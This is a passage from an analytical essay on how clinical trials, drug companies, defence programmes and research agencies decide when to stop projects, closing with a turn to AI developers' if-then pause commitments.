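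The trial also had no preset limit for heart problems like the one the Women's Health Initiative had for breast cancer. The board therefore had to decide how much harm was too much after it had seen both the harm and the benefit to the stomach. The missing limit was probably a bigger defect than the chair's shares, since an entirely independent board could have reached the same decision for the same reasons.

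A later trial settled the matter by comparing rofecoxib with a placebo. In *Cardiovascular Events Associated with Rofecoxib in a Colorectal Adenoma Chemoprevention Trial*, Bresalier, Sandler and colleagues (2005) reported heart attacks, strokes and similar events in 46 patients on rofecoxib and 26 on placebo. The trial's safety board recommended stopping it in September 2004. Merck stopped the trial and withdrew the drug worldwide within days, giving up sales of about $2.5 billion a year.

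### Changing a rule while the trial runs

A fixed rule can become a bad one if a competitor's trial reports results, the standard treatment improves, or patients enrol far faster than planned. The FDA accepts changes to the rule in such cases if the people who propose them have not seen the results by arm. The committee has seen those results, so it may propose changes only for safety. FDA staff generally also avoid seeing the interim results, so that they can judge a proposed change without bias.

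Pfizer and BioNTech made a change of this kind in 2020, during their COVID-19 vaccine trial with more than 43,000 participants. Half received the vaccine and half a placebo. The protocol scheduled interim analyses after 32, 62, 92 and 120 COVID-19 cases, and a final analysis after 164. At each analysis, the vaccine would succeed if few enough of the cases were in the vaccinated group.

| Total cases | Most cases in the vaccinated group for success | Efficacy at that limit |
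|---|---|---|
| 32 | 6 | 77% |
| 62 | 15 | 68% |
| 92 | 25 | 63% |
| 120 | 35 | 59% |
| 164 | 53 | 52% |

Many scientists objected to the planned first look at 32 cases. They thought that was too few to justify vaccinating millions of healthy people, and feared that the company was hurrying to produce a result before the US presidential election on 3 November. After discussions with the FDA, the companies dropped that look and planned to start at 62 cases. Herper (2020) reported in STAT's *Covid-19 vaccine from Pfizer and BioNTech is strongly effective* that the companies left participants' swabs untested in storage during the discussions. When the laboratory resumed testing, the count had reached 94. The committee examined those cases, and on 9 November the companies announced that the vaccine was more than 90 per cent effective. The final analysis found 8 cases among the vaccinated and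 162 on placebo, an efficacy of 95 per cent.

The change was proper because the companies did not know how the cases divided between the arms, and they consulted the regulator before the committee looked at the data. It also made it harder to declare success early, and removing one chance to declare success cannot raise the false-positive rate if the remaining limits stay the same. A sponsor that added a look, or loosened a limit after a disappointing meeting, would deserve much more suspicion.

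Still, a sponsor keeps a lot of control. By leaving the swabs in storage, the companies decided when the committee would have any data to review. With a vaccine this effective, probably only one or two of the first 32 cases would have been in the vaccinated group, so the trial would almost certainly have succeeded at the interim analysis they dropped. The delay probably made little difference to when people got the vaccine, because the FDA also wanted about two months of safety data, which the trial did not have until mid-November. Pfizer did not have the results before the election, though some of President Trump's supporters believed it had held them back.

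### Why sponsors comply

Sponsors probably comply with committees' recommendations mainly because they have not seen the results. A sponsor advised to stop has not spent months studying the graphs, so it has no competing interpretation ready. The FDA advises committees to give sponsors only the minimum data they need to make a reasoned decision. Biogen's handling of aducanumab is good evidence for this explanation, because the company accepted the finding of futility before it saw the results and rejected it afterwards. Managers at an AI developer usually see test results as they arrive, so they would not have this protection against wishful thinking.

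Keeping the sponsor blind to the data also has a commercial advantage, because an employee who knows that a drug is failing has inside information about the company's shares. The FDA notes that an independent committee may protect the sponsor from the problems this can cause.

But sponsors' ignorance of the data only partly explains why they follow their committees' advice, since a sponsor could demand to see the data before deciding. Regulators may also learn of a committee's concerns. If a committee recommends a change because serious, unexpected events are more common on the drug, the sponsor has to investigate whether the finding is reportable. If it concludes that the drug is associated with the events, it must tell the FDA and every investigator in the trial. The FDA could then impose a clinical hold. After the trial, the FDA may also ask for the minutes of the closed sessions and the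 data behind each interim analysis, so a company that had overruled its committee would be seeking approval from officials who could read what the committee had told it.

Investigators must in turn pass on important new information to the ethics boards that oversee research at their hospitals. These boards see much less data than the committee, but each can act on the committee's recommendation at its own site. A sponsor that tried to continue despite a recommendation to stop would soon start losing hospitals from the trial.

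These disclosure duties are much weaker when a trial is stopped for futility. A drug that does nothing causes no excess of serious events, so the sponsor has nothing urgent to report. If disclosure were the main reason sponsors comply, they would defy futility recommendations more often than safety ones. Biogen's case suggests that a sponsor's blindness to the data can be enough to make it comply, even without pressure to disclose, although one case cannot settle the question.

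Liability, like the reporting rules, gives sponsors a reason to follow a committee's advice to stop. If a patient died a week after the sponsor rejected such advice, given in writing, the family's lawyer could easily explain the case to a jury. Merck agreed in 2007 to pay $4.85 billion to settle claims over Vioxx. Those claims came mainly from people who had taken the drug on prescription rather than in a trial, but the sum gives some idea of what a company risks when it appears to have ignored a warning.

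Reputation is harder to measure. Committee members are often senior academics whom the company will need again, and they can resign or complain. In March 2021, AstraZeneca announced that its COVID-19 vaccine was 79 per cent effective in a US trial. The monitoring board objected that the company had used outdated figures, and within a day the US government institute that had helped to fund the trial made the objection public. The dispute embarrassed AstraZeneca considerably, although the revised figure it published two days later was only slightly lower, at 76 per cent.

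All these pressures push a sponsor towards stopping a trial, but they do much less to make it continue when a committee advises carrying on. The sponsor of CONVINCE, a trial of blood-pressure drugs in more than 16,000 people, closed it two years early for commercial reasons, and no committee could have made it pay for the rest.

They also have no effect until a committee recommends something. In VIGOR, Merck never had to choose whether to obey, because its board advised it to continue. A sponsor that wants a lenient committee can try to appoint one, and nobody outside the closed session will know how lenient it has been until the trial is over. The 2024 draft would make it harder to replace a committee that turned out to be strict, by requiring the charter to say how members can be removed or the committee disbanded, and how the sponsor will tell the FDA its reasons.

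## Go/no-go decisions inside drug companies

After a phase 2 trial, a company has to decide whether to pay for phase 3. It has no monitoring committee to advise it, and nobody outside the company can make it drop a drug merely for being mediocre. Biogen's staff were still blind to the data when the company accepted the futility finding on aducanumab, but the people deciding whether to start phase 3 have all seen the phase 2 data, and many of them have worked on the drug for years.

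Mistakes in go/no-go decisions are expensive. *Organizational Scope and Investment* (Guedj and Scharfstein, 2004) cites an estimate that large companies spent an average of $15 million on a phase 1 trial, $24 million on phase 2 and $86 million on phase 3, in 2000 dollars. Fewer than one in ten compounds that enter clinical trials reach the market, according to *Model-based Drug Development* (Lalonde, Kowalski and colleagues, 2007).

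### A gate with numbers

A drug can beat a placebo by a statistically significant margin and still do too little to be worth taking, so significance alone is a poor guide to whether a company should continue developing it. Lalonde and colleagues proposed comparing the trial result with two values chosen beforehand, and the statistician Paul Frewer and others later turned the idea into a systematic procedure. The target value is the effect the company wants, and the lower reference value is the smallest effect it would accept.

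The company also decides how often it is willing to be wrong. The false-stop risk is the chance of dropping a drug that is as good as the target, and Frewer (2018) gives 10 per cent as the typical choice. The false-go risk is the chance of continuing with a drug that is no better than the minimum. If the company accepts 20 per cent for that, the rule is

stop if estimate + 1.28 × standard error < target

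go if estimate − 0.84 × standard error > minimum, unless the result is already a stop

and pause in all other cases. A normally distributed estimate has a 10 per cent chance of falling more than 1.28 standard errors below the true effect, and a 20 per cent chance of landing more than 0.84 above it.

Suppose the drug is for high blood pressure. The company hopes it will lower systolic pressure by 6 mmHg more than a placebo does, and would not pursue it for less than 3. The phase 2 trial gives an estimate of 4 with a standard error of 2. The upper figure is 4 + 2.56 = 6.56, which is above the target, so the company doesn't stop. The lower figure is 4 − 1.68 = 2.32, which is below the minimum, so it doesn't go ahead. The company pauses instead, even though the z-value of 2.0 would have passed the ordinary 5 per cent test.

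With this standard error, an estimate below 3.4 means stop and one above 4.7 means go. The chance of each decision depends on how good the drug really is.

| True effect | Stop | Pause | Go |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 96% | 3% | 1% |
| 3 mmHg (the minimum) | 59% | 21% | 20% |
| 4.5 mmHg | 30% | 24% | 46% |
| 6 mmHg (the target) | 10% | 16% | 74% |

The pause zone lets the company run a smaller trial and settle doubtful cases with other evidence. If it enrolled twice as many patients, the standard error would fall to 1.41, both limits would be about 4.2, and the pause zone would disappear. In a still larger trial, the drug could prove convincingly better than the minimum and convincingly worse than the target. The rule above would stop it, but some companies might want to sell such a drug, and they should decide whether they would before they see the data.

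Frewer recommends designing each study with the decision in mind and interpreting the results against a framework agreed in advance. According to a 2018 University of Tokyo seminar note, such frameworks had come into use in drug development, mainly at the largest companies.

The people who choose the two values can still bias the outcome. If the project team had persuaded its managers that a fall of 2 mmHg was worth having, the same estimate of 4 would have been a go. The company also needs to define what happens after a pause. If each pause leads to a new trial of the same size, judged separately from the earlier ones, the chance of going ahead with a drug that only reaches the minimum rises from 20 to about 25 per cent. This increase is fairly small, but a team that can also get stops reclassified as pauses will eventually get a go.

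### Companies with one drug

Guedj and Scharfstein looked for signs that companies keep developing drugs for too long. They expected the problem to be worst in small companies with only one or two drugs in development, where dropping a drug may mean closing the company.

They begin with a simple model. A company that cares only about money should run a phase 2 trial if

p × X − I ≥ A

where p is the chance of success, X is what success would be worth, I is the cost of the trial and A is what the company could get for the drug by giving up now. Suppose the trial costs $24 million, success would be worth $200 million, the chance of success is 10 per cent and nobody would buy the drug. The expected return is $20 million, so the company should stop. But the managers also get something from continuing, such as keeping their jobs or using skills that only this project needs. Guedj and Scharfstein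 add this private benefit, b, to the left-hand side. If b is more than $4 million, the managers run the trial. The same term can represent honest over-optimism.

In a larger company, the project's own staff have similar feelings about it, but more senior managers make the decision. They have other drugs to choose from and no particular reason to favour this one.

The study followed 235 cancer drugs that publicly traded companies began testing in people between 1990 and 2002. The researchers classed companies with annual revenue of up to $30 million as small, and divided those small companies by whether they held more than $30 million in cash.

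| | Larger companies | Small, with little cash | Small, with plenty of cash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs in phase 1 | 139 | 55 | 41 |
| Entered phase 2 within two years | 63 (45%) | 28 (51%) | 31 (76%) |
| Of those, entered phase 3 within three more years | 22 (35%) | 7 (25%) | 1 (3%) |
| Share of all phase 1 drugs that reached phase 3 in that time | 16% | 13% | 2% |

The phase 2 results were also worse at small companies. Tumours shrank in 6 per cent of their patients, compared with 12 per cent at larger companies. At the small companies with plenty of cash, the figure was 4 per cent.

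Guedj and Scharfstein found little sign that small companies were taking bigger risks for bigger payoffs, which would have justified continuing at longer odds. The small companies' drugs were hardly more novel, and controlling for novelty and market size did not change the result. The small companies' drugs that reached the market earned an average of $13 million each in their first year, compared with $100 million for the larger companies' drugs, although small companies launched only seven.

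The last row of the table suggests that reluctance to stop was not the only explanation. If the small companies had started with equally good drugs and carried more of them into phase 2, at least as many should have reached phase 3. But only one of the cash-rich companies' 41 drugs did. Their drugs were probably worse from the start, or they had trouble paying for phase 3. *A Breath of Fresh Air*, which compares biotech and established companies across more than 3,000 projects, treats such selection as a central problem because companies choose which compounds to test for commercial as well as technical reasons.

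But if managers could tell that their drugs were worse, they should have stopped more of them after phase 1. They may not have been able to tell. In the study as a whole, neither tumour shrinkage nor toxicity in phase 1 had a statistically significant effect on whether a company continued. With only 235 drugs, the analysis could have missed a moderate effect, but cash seems to have influenced the decision more than the clinical results did.

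About five in eight of the small companies' drugs were in an alliance, in which a large drug company typically paid for development in return for the right to sell the drug. Small companies with a partner moved drugs into phase 2 about as often as those without one, even though a partner might be expected to withhold its money when the figures were poor, like the brother in the café example.

A well-funded research group that has worked for years on a single alignment approach has much in common with the companies in the right-hand column.

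*Excess Commitment in R&D* (Guenzel and Liu, 2024) relies less on comparing different kinds of company. It studies delays that held up one phase of testing but appeared unrelated to the drug's quality. These delays made companies substantially less likely to end the project afterwards, even though the loss of patent time should have made them slightly more willing to stop. The effect was stronger when the chief executive had personally started the project, and when their pay depended more on the share price. The delayed projects also took investment away from other projects.

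### Truth-seeking and progression-seeking

Many companies have tried to end weak projects before they reach the expensive trials. *Why is it hard to terminate failing projects in pharmaceutical R&D?* (Peck, Lendrem and colleagues, 2015) discusses these "quick-kill" strategies and the barriers to using them. In an interview with The Medicine Maker, Dennis Lendrem described a meeting that shows one of these barriers.

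The company was deciding whether to ask the FDA for permission to begin testing a drug in people. The data did not look great, and the team debated whether it needed more toxicity results. Those who wanted to file right away argued that another study would cause a delay and might produce more bad news. The company also had a quota of applications to file that year. Lendrem thought the quota was irrelevant and the company should either drop the drug or run the study.

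He calls his own attitude truth-seeking and the other progression-seeking. A truth-seeking team runs the experiment most likely to expose a fatal flaw, and runs it early. A progression-seeking team does whatever will get the drug to the next stage, and may avoid an experiment because it could be informative.

Suppose an extra toxicity study costs $1 million and has a 30 per cent chance of revealing a flaw that would otherwise emerge in a $24 million phase 2 trial. Net of its own cost, the study saves the company about $6 million on average. But a manager whose bonus depends on filing this year has a 30 per cent chance of losing it because the study reveals the flaw, and may lose it anyway because the study delays the filing.

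Brutal objectivity does not seem to be enough to make failing projects easy to terminate, although Lendrem has said it is. The people who wanted to file were responding sensibly to a target that somebody senior had set, and more objectivity about the drug would not have changed the target. Results are also rarely so clear that continuing would be embarrassing. Guedj and Scharfstein point out that reasonable people often interpret the same trial differently, so a progression-seeking manager can usually find a respectable argument for continuing. Such managers also rarely face the consequences, because phase 3 results may arrive five years later, when they have moved to another job.

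### An experiment on executives

Psychologists and management researchers call this tendency escalation of commitment. In *Pulling the Plug to Stop the New Product Drain*, Boulding, Morgan and Staelin (1997) tested several remedies for it. They gave senior executives a business case about a new product that was failing after launch, and asked them whether to continue or withdraw it.

Biyalogorsky, Boulding and Staelin (2006) used a similar case in a later experiment, described in *Stuck in the Past*. Participants decide whether a company should spend $2.5 million on machinery to make an improved truck valve. The forecasts are good, and participants nearly always launch the valve. Two years later, its market share is far below the forecast because of a production problem that nobody can fix. The market has grown faster than expected and the sales force is happy, but the company would now make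 much more by selling the machinery than by keeping the product. Participants have the figures that show this.

In the 1997 experiment, the researchers showed the financial information to 20 academic experts, and all of them stopped. In a control group of 41 managers, 27 stopped. In the other groups, between 45 and 100 per cent of the managers continued, depending on the conditions.

Giving managers better information about the product, or having them commit at launch to a stopping rule of their own, did little to reduce their tendency to continue. Committing them to a rule that was already fixed for them worked considerably better, and bringing in a new person to make the decision worked slightly better still, but neither brought that tendency down to the control group's level.

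Managers who write their own rule probably build their optimism into it, and they may feel entitled to reinterpret a limit they chose themselves. AI developers mostly write their own tripwires, which is close to the arrangement that did little good here. However, this was a paper exercise with no jobs at stake, and the researchers designed the case so that stopping was clearly right. Real stakes would probably make managers more reluctant to stop, and real data would make it easier for them to justify continuing.

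The later experiment helps explain why a new decision-maker might work. Its 142 participants were mostly business students, with some middle managers. One group made the launch decision themselves, and the researchers told them success would put them on the fast track to senior management. The others only gave anonymous forecasts while an imaginary boss decided. Of the 130 people whose answers the researchers analysed, 68 continued with the failing valve.

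People who had made the launch decision continued more often. But once Biyalogorsky and colleagues controlled for participants' beliefs about the valve's prospects, having made the decision no longer had a statistically significant effect. The main cause was that people who began with a favourable opinion gave too little weight to the bad news, whether or not they had been responsible for the launch. If so, a new decision-maker may not help much after spending a week hearing the old team's case for the product. It would be better to show the newcomer the current figures first.

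### Reforms at AstraZeneca and Lilly

AstraZeneca's record in the late 2000s looks like the result of progression-seeking. BioCentury's *R is for readout* (2018) reports that the company moved more compounds into late-stage development than the industry average, but that they failed at a higher rate, with inadequate safety among the main reasons.

AstraZeneca reviewed its projects from 2005 to 2010 and drew up the 5R framework, described in *Lessons learned from the fate of AstraZeneca's drug pipeline* (2014). Teams had to show that they had the right target in the body, the right tissue (meaning that enough of the drug reached it), the right safety, the right patients and the right commercial potential. The review added a sixth factor, the right culture.

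AstraZeneca introduced its 5R framework in 2011. In 2012–2016, 19 per cent of its drug candidates completed phase 3, compared with 4 per cent in 2005–2010, according to BioCentury's *AstraZeneca says 5R framework increased productivity* (2018).

This is a large improvement, but it's hard to know how much of it the framework caused. The executive who ran the research unit led the study, which had no comparison group. *Impact of a five-dimensional framework on R&D productivity at AstraZeneca* acknowledges that the company started from below the industry average, so some recovery was likely anyway. BioCentury noted that the data covered well-established targets and conventional types of drug, and said novel biology would be a more informative test.

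The success rate is also a poor measure of whether a company stops projects well. A candidate dropped in phase 1 counts as a failure, just as one that fails in phase 3 does, so stopping sooner saves money without directly improving the rate. AstraZeneca could have improved its rate by rejecting more compounds before they became candidates, but it seems more likely that it also changed the kinds of drug it worked on. If it had 100 compounds, of which 4 would succeed, reaching 19 per cent by rejection alone would have meant rejecting 79 of the 96 failures and keeping all 4 successes.

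*A decade of innovation in pharmaceutical R&D* (Owens, Raddad and colleagues, 2015) describes how Eli Lilly reformed early development by giving it to Chorus, a small unit within the company that operated independently. Chorus took drugs from candidate selection to clinical proof of concept, the first reasonable evidence that a drug works in patients. Lilly rewarded the unit for early answers, so its staff had less reason to avoid an experiment that might end a project. They also had other drugs to work on, unlike managers at a company with only one.

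An early answer from Chorus could save Lilly the cost of a large trial. But the unit's success rate would be hard to compare with the rest of the company's, because Lilly chose which drugs to send to Chorus, and that choice could make the unit look better or worse than it was.

A unit rewarded for quick answers may drop some drugs that would have worked. Stating a gate's false-stop risk at least makes the company decide how many such losses it will accept. These losses are hard to count afterwards, because companies seldom pay to finish developing a drug they have abandoned.

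## Cancellation rules in weapons programmes and public research

The US Congress passed the Nunn-McCurdy Act to overcome managers' reluctance to stop programmes. The act makes cancellation the default when the cost of a large weapons programme rises too far. The defence secretary can save the programme only by certifying in writing that it should continue, and the Department of Defense has done so in most cases.

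### The thresholds

The Nunn-McCurdy Act dates from 1982, when the Black Hawk helicopter and the Patriot missile had recently overrun their budgets. At first it mainly required the Defense Department to report large overruns to Congress. Representative Dave McCurdy, one of its two sponsors, expected the prospect of bad publicity to make senior officials ask whether a programme was worth its new price. Senator John Tower compared reporting after the event to "closing the gate after the horse has galloped off into the boondocks", according to the Congressional Research Service's 2016 report *The Nunn-McCurdy Act*.

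The law uses unit costs. The main measure is

programme acquisition unit cost = (development + procurement + construction) / number of units

and a second measure counts procurement alone. A programme is in breach if either one rises far enough above an official estimate, called a baseline.

| | Significant breach | Critical breach |
|---|---|---|
| Above the current baseline | 15% | 25% |
| Above the original baseline | 30% | 50% |

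Congress added the second row in 2006 because the department could avoid a breach by revising the baseline. If the price of a $100 million aircraft rises by 20 per cent three times, and the department sets a new baseline after each rise, the aircraft ends up costing $173 million without ever having been 25 per cent above its current baseline. It is 73 per cent above its original baseline, which is well past the critical threshold. The change had an immediate effect. *Trends in Nunn-McCurdy Cost Breaches for Major Defense Acquisition Programs* (2011), by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), counted 17 breaches in 2005 reports, 13 of them against the original baseline.

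Unit cost can also give a false alarm. The department cut a planned order of small bombs from 24,000 to 12,600. The price of each bomb fell from $24,000 to $23,000, but the acquisition unit cost rose by 17 per cent, a significant breach, because the programme spread its fixed costs over fewer bombs. These figures imply fixed costs of about $166 million, or $6,900 a bomb on the planned order and $13,200 on the reduced one. Since 2012, a programme whose critical breach comes mainly from a change in quantity can keep its existing approval, as long as rising costs or delays did not cause the change.

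### Terminate unless certified

A significant breach requires only a report to Congress. After a critical breach, the department must find the root cause and estimate what it would cost to finish the programme, modify it or replace it. Since 2009, the secretary "shall terminate the program" unless he certifies five things within 60 days of the deadline for the cost report. In the statute's text on govinfo, these are that:

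- continuing the programme is essential to national security;
- no cheaper alternative would acceptably meet the military requirement;
- the Pentagon's director of cost assessment has found the new unit-cost estimates reasonable;
- the programme is a higher priority than those that will lose money to pay for it;
- its managers are able to control unit costs.

The secretary must still restructure a certified programme to deal with the root cause, and must withdraw its latest milestone approval. Milestones are the points at which the Pentagon decides whether a programme can enter its next phase, and a programme needs Milestone B approval to enter full engineering development. Until the programme gets a new approval, it generally cannot sign new contracts or extend old ones, although the official in charge of the milestone can allow whatever the restructuring needs.

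The weakness is that the department that wants the weapon also certifies that it meets the conditions for an exception, whereas a drug company cannot lift the FDA's clinical hold on its own trial. Most of the five conditions are also matters of opinion. Even the test for alternatives depends on a requirement that the military wrote, so a cheaper weapon can be ruled out for doing slightly less.

### How many programmes the law has ended

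GAO counted 74 breaches between 1997 and 2009, of which 39 were critical. The Congressional Research Service lists another 13 critical breaches from 2010 to 2015. That makes 52 critical breaches in 19 years, though one programme can account for several. A missile-warning satellite system breached the thresholds four times.

The same report names four programmes that the department ended after a critical breach: a Navy missile-defence system in 2001, an Army reconnaissance helicopter in 2008, and later the VH-71 presidential helicopter and a family of vehicle radios. That is about one termination for every 13 critical breaches. The count may be too high, because GAO found it unclear whether the breach led to the VH-71's cancellation. GAO was equally unsure about four cancelled programmes outside this count, including the Comanche helicopter.

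Making termination the default seems to have changed little. Of the programmes with critical breaches in 2010–2015, only the radios are on the list of terminations, a rate of one in 13. The earlier rate was the same if the VH-71 is counted in the earlier period, but with so few cancellations, a real change could easily go unnoticed.

The terminations are poor evidence that the rule is binding, because it is not clear that the department gave up a weapon it still wanted in either case. The Navy system had performed badly, and the Army secretary wanted another way of getting a helicopter "at the best price and as soon as possible".

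### Sentinel

The LGM-35A Sentinel is a nuclear missile meant to replace the Air Force's Minuteman III. It passed Milestone B in September 2020, with an estimated cost of $77.7 billion. On 18 January 2024 the Air Force told Congress that Sentinel was in critical breach.

At that point the overrun was 37 per cent. By the end of the review in July it was 81 per cent, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Sentinel ICBM Survives Pentagon Review, But Cost Jumps 81%*. The Department of Defense put the cost of a "reasonably modified" Sentinel at $140.9 billion. Military Times' *US Air Force sees early 2030s rollout for revamped Sentinel nuclear missile* (2026) reports that the cost had been heading for about $160 billion before the review. The $140.9 billion estimate, and therefore the 81 per cent overrun, excludes a new warhead expected to cost $15.9 billion, according to Arms Control Today's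 *Overbudget ICBM Program Survives Review*.

William LaPlante, the under secretary responsible for buying weapons, led the review and certified that Sentinel met all five conditions. He also decided whether the programme passed its milestones. He withdrew its Milestone B approval and ordered the Air Force to restructure it. The department published no report of the review, so outsiders cannot check how the department ruled out alternatives such as keeping the Minuteman longer.

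That alternative is partly happening anyway. GAO found that Sentinel's delays may require the Minuteman to stay in service through 2050, 14 years longer than planned, according to Military Times' *Sentinel ICBM program hit by software delays, Minuteman extension risks* (2026).

Most of the cost growth was in the silos, launch centres and other ground works. The Air Force had hoped to reuse the Minuteman's silos, but in spring 2025 it decided to dig 450 new ones. In an official notice that October, quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Sentinel ICBM review reopens as Air Force turns to new silos*, it called its earlier plan "unachievable". It expects to finish a new environmental study in spring 2028. Hadley (2026) reports in *Air Force May Buy Land for 120 New Sentinel ICBM Silos* that up to 120 of the new silos could be on land the Air Force does not yet own.

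The estimate LaPlante certified as reasonable in 2024 was therefore probably for a system that nobody will build. In April 2026, the general in charge promised a new estimate by the summer, according to Defense Daily's *Sentinel Cost Estimate To Be Provided This Summer*. Aviation Week's *USAF Sentinel Design Matures And Tests Continue Ahead Of Key Decision* reported in September that the estimate was still not ready.

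In February 2026 the Air Force was aiming for a new Milestone B decision on its Sentinel missile by the end of the year and a first working capability in the early 2030s, rather than the original date of 2029. GAO put the first flight in March 2028, about four years late. Northrop Grumman, the main contractor, later said the Air Force had approved a first flight test for 2027, according to Interfax's *ВВС США утвердило намеченное на 2027 год первое летное испытание МБР Sentinel*.

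Work on Sentinel continued after it lost its approval. *Delivering deterrence*, a U.S. Air Force statement from February 2026, describes how the service and its contractors carried on with technical work throughout the restructuring. Northrop Grumman counts more than 10,000 specialists and 500 suppliers on the programme. Cancelling it would put many of those jobs at risk, and the president, the Pentagon and most of Congress also want a new land-based missile, so a certification requirement was never likely to end the programme.

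### Toothless or useful

The Project On Government Oversight, a watchdog group, argues in *Amend Nunn-McCurdy Act to Improve Defense Acquisition Oversight* that the Nunn-McCurdy mechanism isn't working because a breach rarely leads to cancellation. It cites the F-35 fighter, which continued after a critical breach even though its cost had nearly doubled.

The law may be useful even though it leads to few cancellations. Most of these weapons may have been worth having at the higher price, or the threat of a breach may have made officials fix the worst problems early. The case for the law is that it forces officials to admit that the old plan won't work. Sentinel is a fairly good example. In its February 2026 report, GAO treated the breach as a chance to correct problems with Sentinel's design tools, performance requirements and launch facilities. The Air Force might have dropped its plan for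 the old silos anyway, but the breach required the defence secretary's office to find the root causes of the overrun and explain them to Congress.

Restructuring comes late, though. Of the 37 breaches between 2007 and 2015, 20 occurred after production had begun, when there is less left to change. It can take 255 days or more from when a manager suspects a critical breach to when the secretary certifies the programme. The Joint Staff, which advises the military's most senior officers, has tried to get earlier warning with what it calls a Nunn-McCurdy "trip wire". This triggers a review of the causes of cost growth while there is still time to act on them, without the threat of cancellation.

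The claim that the law deters optimistic estimates is harder to support. Breaches fell from an average of about 5.7 a year in the 13 years from 1997 to 2.4 a year in the ten years from 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *DOD Cost Overruns and The Nunn-McCurdy Act* (2025). But the service's 2016 report found that few analysts credited the act. Tighter budgets, fewer new programmes and better cost estimates may all have contributed.

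Managers can also avoid a breach without controlling costs. The Marine Corps reportedly cut a planned purchase of attack helicopters from 105 to 58, which the programme's manager said was to avoid a critical breach. Some expensive programmes now use a faster route called the middle tier of acquisition, which may put them outside the law's reporting rules. In its 2026 assessment of weapons programmes, GAO reported that the route's cost had risen because more of the largest programmes were using it. GAO also found that several major programmes had delayed interim steps without moving their delivery dates, and questioned how realistic those dates were.

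A simple calculation shows why deterrence is likely to be weak. Suppose a weapon will really cost $10 billion. With an honest estimate, it has a 50 per cent chance of approval. If its backers say $7 billion, the chance is 80 per cent, but a critical breach is certain to follow. If one critical breach in 13 leads to termination, the chance that the weapon is approved and survives is

0.80 × 12/13 = 74 per cent

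so the backers do better by giving the low figure. Honesty would pay only if more than three critical breaches in eight led to termination. Like drug-company managers, most of the backers will also have changed jobs by the time the breach comes, perhaps five or ten years later.

Nunn-McCurdy is almost ineffective as a cancellation rule. It is better at making the Defense Department admit an overrun, explain it and draw up a new plan. Without it, Congress would probably learn of many overruns later.

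### ARPA-E's negotiated milestones

Some public bodies end projects that their researchers want to continue. One is ARPA-E, a US Department of Energy agency that began funding high-risk energy research in 2009. A conventional research grant usually runs to its planned end unless something goes badly wrong, but ARPA-E uses cooperative agreements, which give the government a substantial role in running the work.

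After the agency selects a project, its programme director negotiates technical milestones and dates with the research team. A battery team might have to reach a certain energy density in the first year and keep it through a set number of charging cycles in the second. Some milestones are formal go/no-go points. The director reviews progress, usually every quarter, and visits the laboratory. If the team misses a milestone, the director can help it fix the problem, change the plan or budget, or move to end the project.

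Anna Goldstein and Michael Kearney (2020) studied this system in *Know when to fold 'em*, using the agency's own project records. Staff managed risk not only by ending projects but also by revising milestones, budgets and timetables as results came in. The study covers one agency and has no comparison group of similar projects that were not actively managed, so it cannot show that active management led to better technology.

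The danger of this flexibility is that a director can rewrite a milestone that a favourite project is about to miss, much as the Pentagon used to revise baselines. But ARPA-E's directors have less reason to do so. Each one oversees a group of projects, so money saved on one can go to another. They also serve for only about three years, and many projects pass to someone who did not choose them. In the 1997 experiment on executives by Boulding and colleagues, bringing in a new decision-maker worked better than any other remedy.

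### DARPA's metrics

ARPA-E was modelled on DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. DARPA usually divides a programme into phases and sets measurable goals for each one, often in the call for proposals. A contract typically pays for one phase, with later phases as options that the agency can decline. A team that misses its goals is not entitled to funding for the next phase.

In its Nano Air Vehicle programme, DARPA wanted a tiny aircraft that could fly indoors. AeroVironment, a drone maker, built one that flapped its wings like a hummingbird. When the company announced its results in February 2011, it listed the flight tests that DARPA had set for the second phase. The aircraft had to:

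- hover for one minute inside an imaginary sphere two metres across;
- withstand a sideways gust of two metres per second without drifting more than one metre downwind;
- hover for eight minutes without outside power;
- go from hovering to forward flight at 11 miles per hour and back again;
- fly through an ordinary doorway into a building and out again.

AeroVironment said that its aircraft, which weighed 19 grams, had passed them all.

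These are good criteria because two people who disagree about the programme's value could watch the same flight and agree on whether the aircraft had passed. They are less useful for judging whether the project is worth pursuing. An aircraft that can hover for eight minutes may still be useless to a soldier, and the hummingbird remained a demonstrator. Passing a technical gate shows that a team can meet the agency's requirements, so the agency has to choose requirements that matter.

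DARPA and Sentinel belong to the same department, which suggests that the difference comes more from procedures than from people. At DARPA, funding for the next phase stops unless someone approves it. Under Nunn-McCurdy, termination is formally the default, but work continues while officials prepare the certification.

### Project Foghorn

X, the research laboratory owned by Google's parent company, Alphabet, ended Project Foghorn under a rule that the project's team had helped to set. The project aimed to make fuel from seawater, which holds carbon dioxide in a much more concentrated form than air does. Researchers had found a way to extract the carbon dioxide using electricity and membranes. Combining it with hydrogen would produce methanol, which can power vehicles. If the electricity came from clean sources, burning the fuel would add little carbon to the atmosphere.

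The chemistry worked, but the team, led by Kathy Hannun, also needed a price that people would pay. It set a target of about $5 for the equivalent of a gallon of petrol within about five years, which would have been competitive only in countries where petrol was expensive. Hydrogen remained costly, the price of oil fell sharply from 2014, and the team could not find a believable way to meet its target. X ended the project in 2016.

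The Foghorn team lost the project and any chance of building a company around it, but their jobs did not depend on it. Astro Teller, who runs X, said in a talk that year that X had given bonuses to everyone on teams that ended their projects. Hannun stayed at X and worked on heating homes with energy from underground, which became a separate company, Dandelion, in 2017. The Foghorn researchers also published their cost analysis so others could use it if hydrogen became cheaper.

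X publicises its cancellations because they support its reputation for bold research, and outsiders hear mostly about the ones that went smoothly. Foghorn was also a fairly easy case because cheap oil had made the conclusion hard to dispute. Still, many projects with equally poor prospects continue for years. Unlike the managers of a company with a single drug, Hannun's team could admit the fuel was too expensive and start on something else the following month.

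A laboratory that rewards people for stopping projects will sometimes drop an idea that needed another five years, and a five-year price target disadvantages any technology whose costs fall slowly. X could accept such losses because it had plenty of other ideas to try. That would be harder for the Air Force, which has no other new land-based missile in development.

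## AI developers' pause commitments and what happened to them

AI developers usually write their tripwires as if-then commitments like Karnofsky's, which pair a capability threshold with the safeguards it requires. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) describes the complete version as two measured thresholds, one for the risk and one for the controls against it.

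For example, a developer might test whether its model can guide an amateur through the steps of making a dangerous virus. If the amateur completes eight steps out of ten, the developer's filters must block 99.9 per cent of attempts to get such help. If the filters block only 97 per cent, the developer pauses until the filters improve.

Unlike a trial's stopping rule, such a commitment always lets the developer continue once its safeguards are good enough. It therefore requires a pause, and tests the developer's willingness to wait, only if the model gains the dangerous ability before the safeguards are ready.

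### What twelve developers promised

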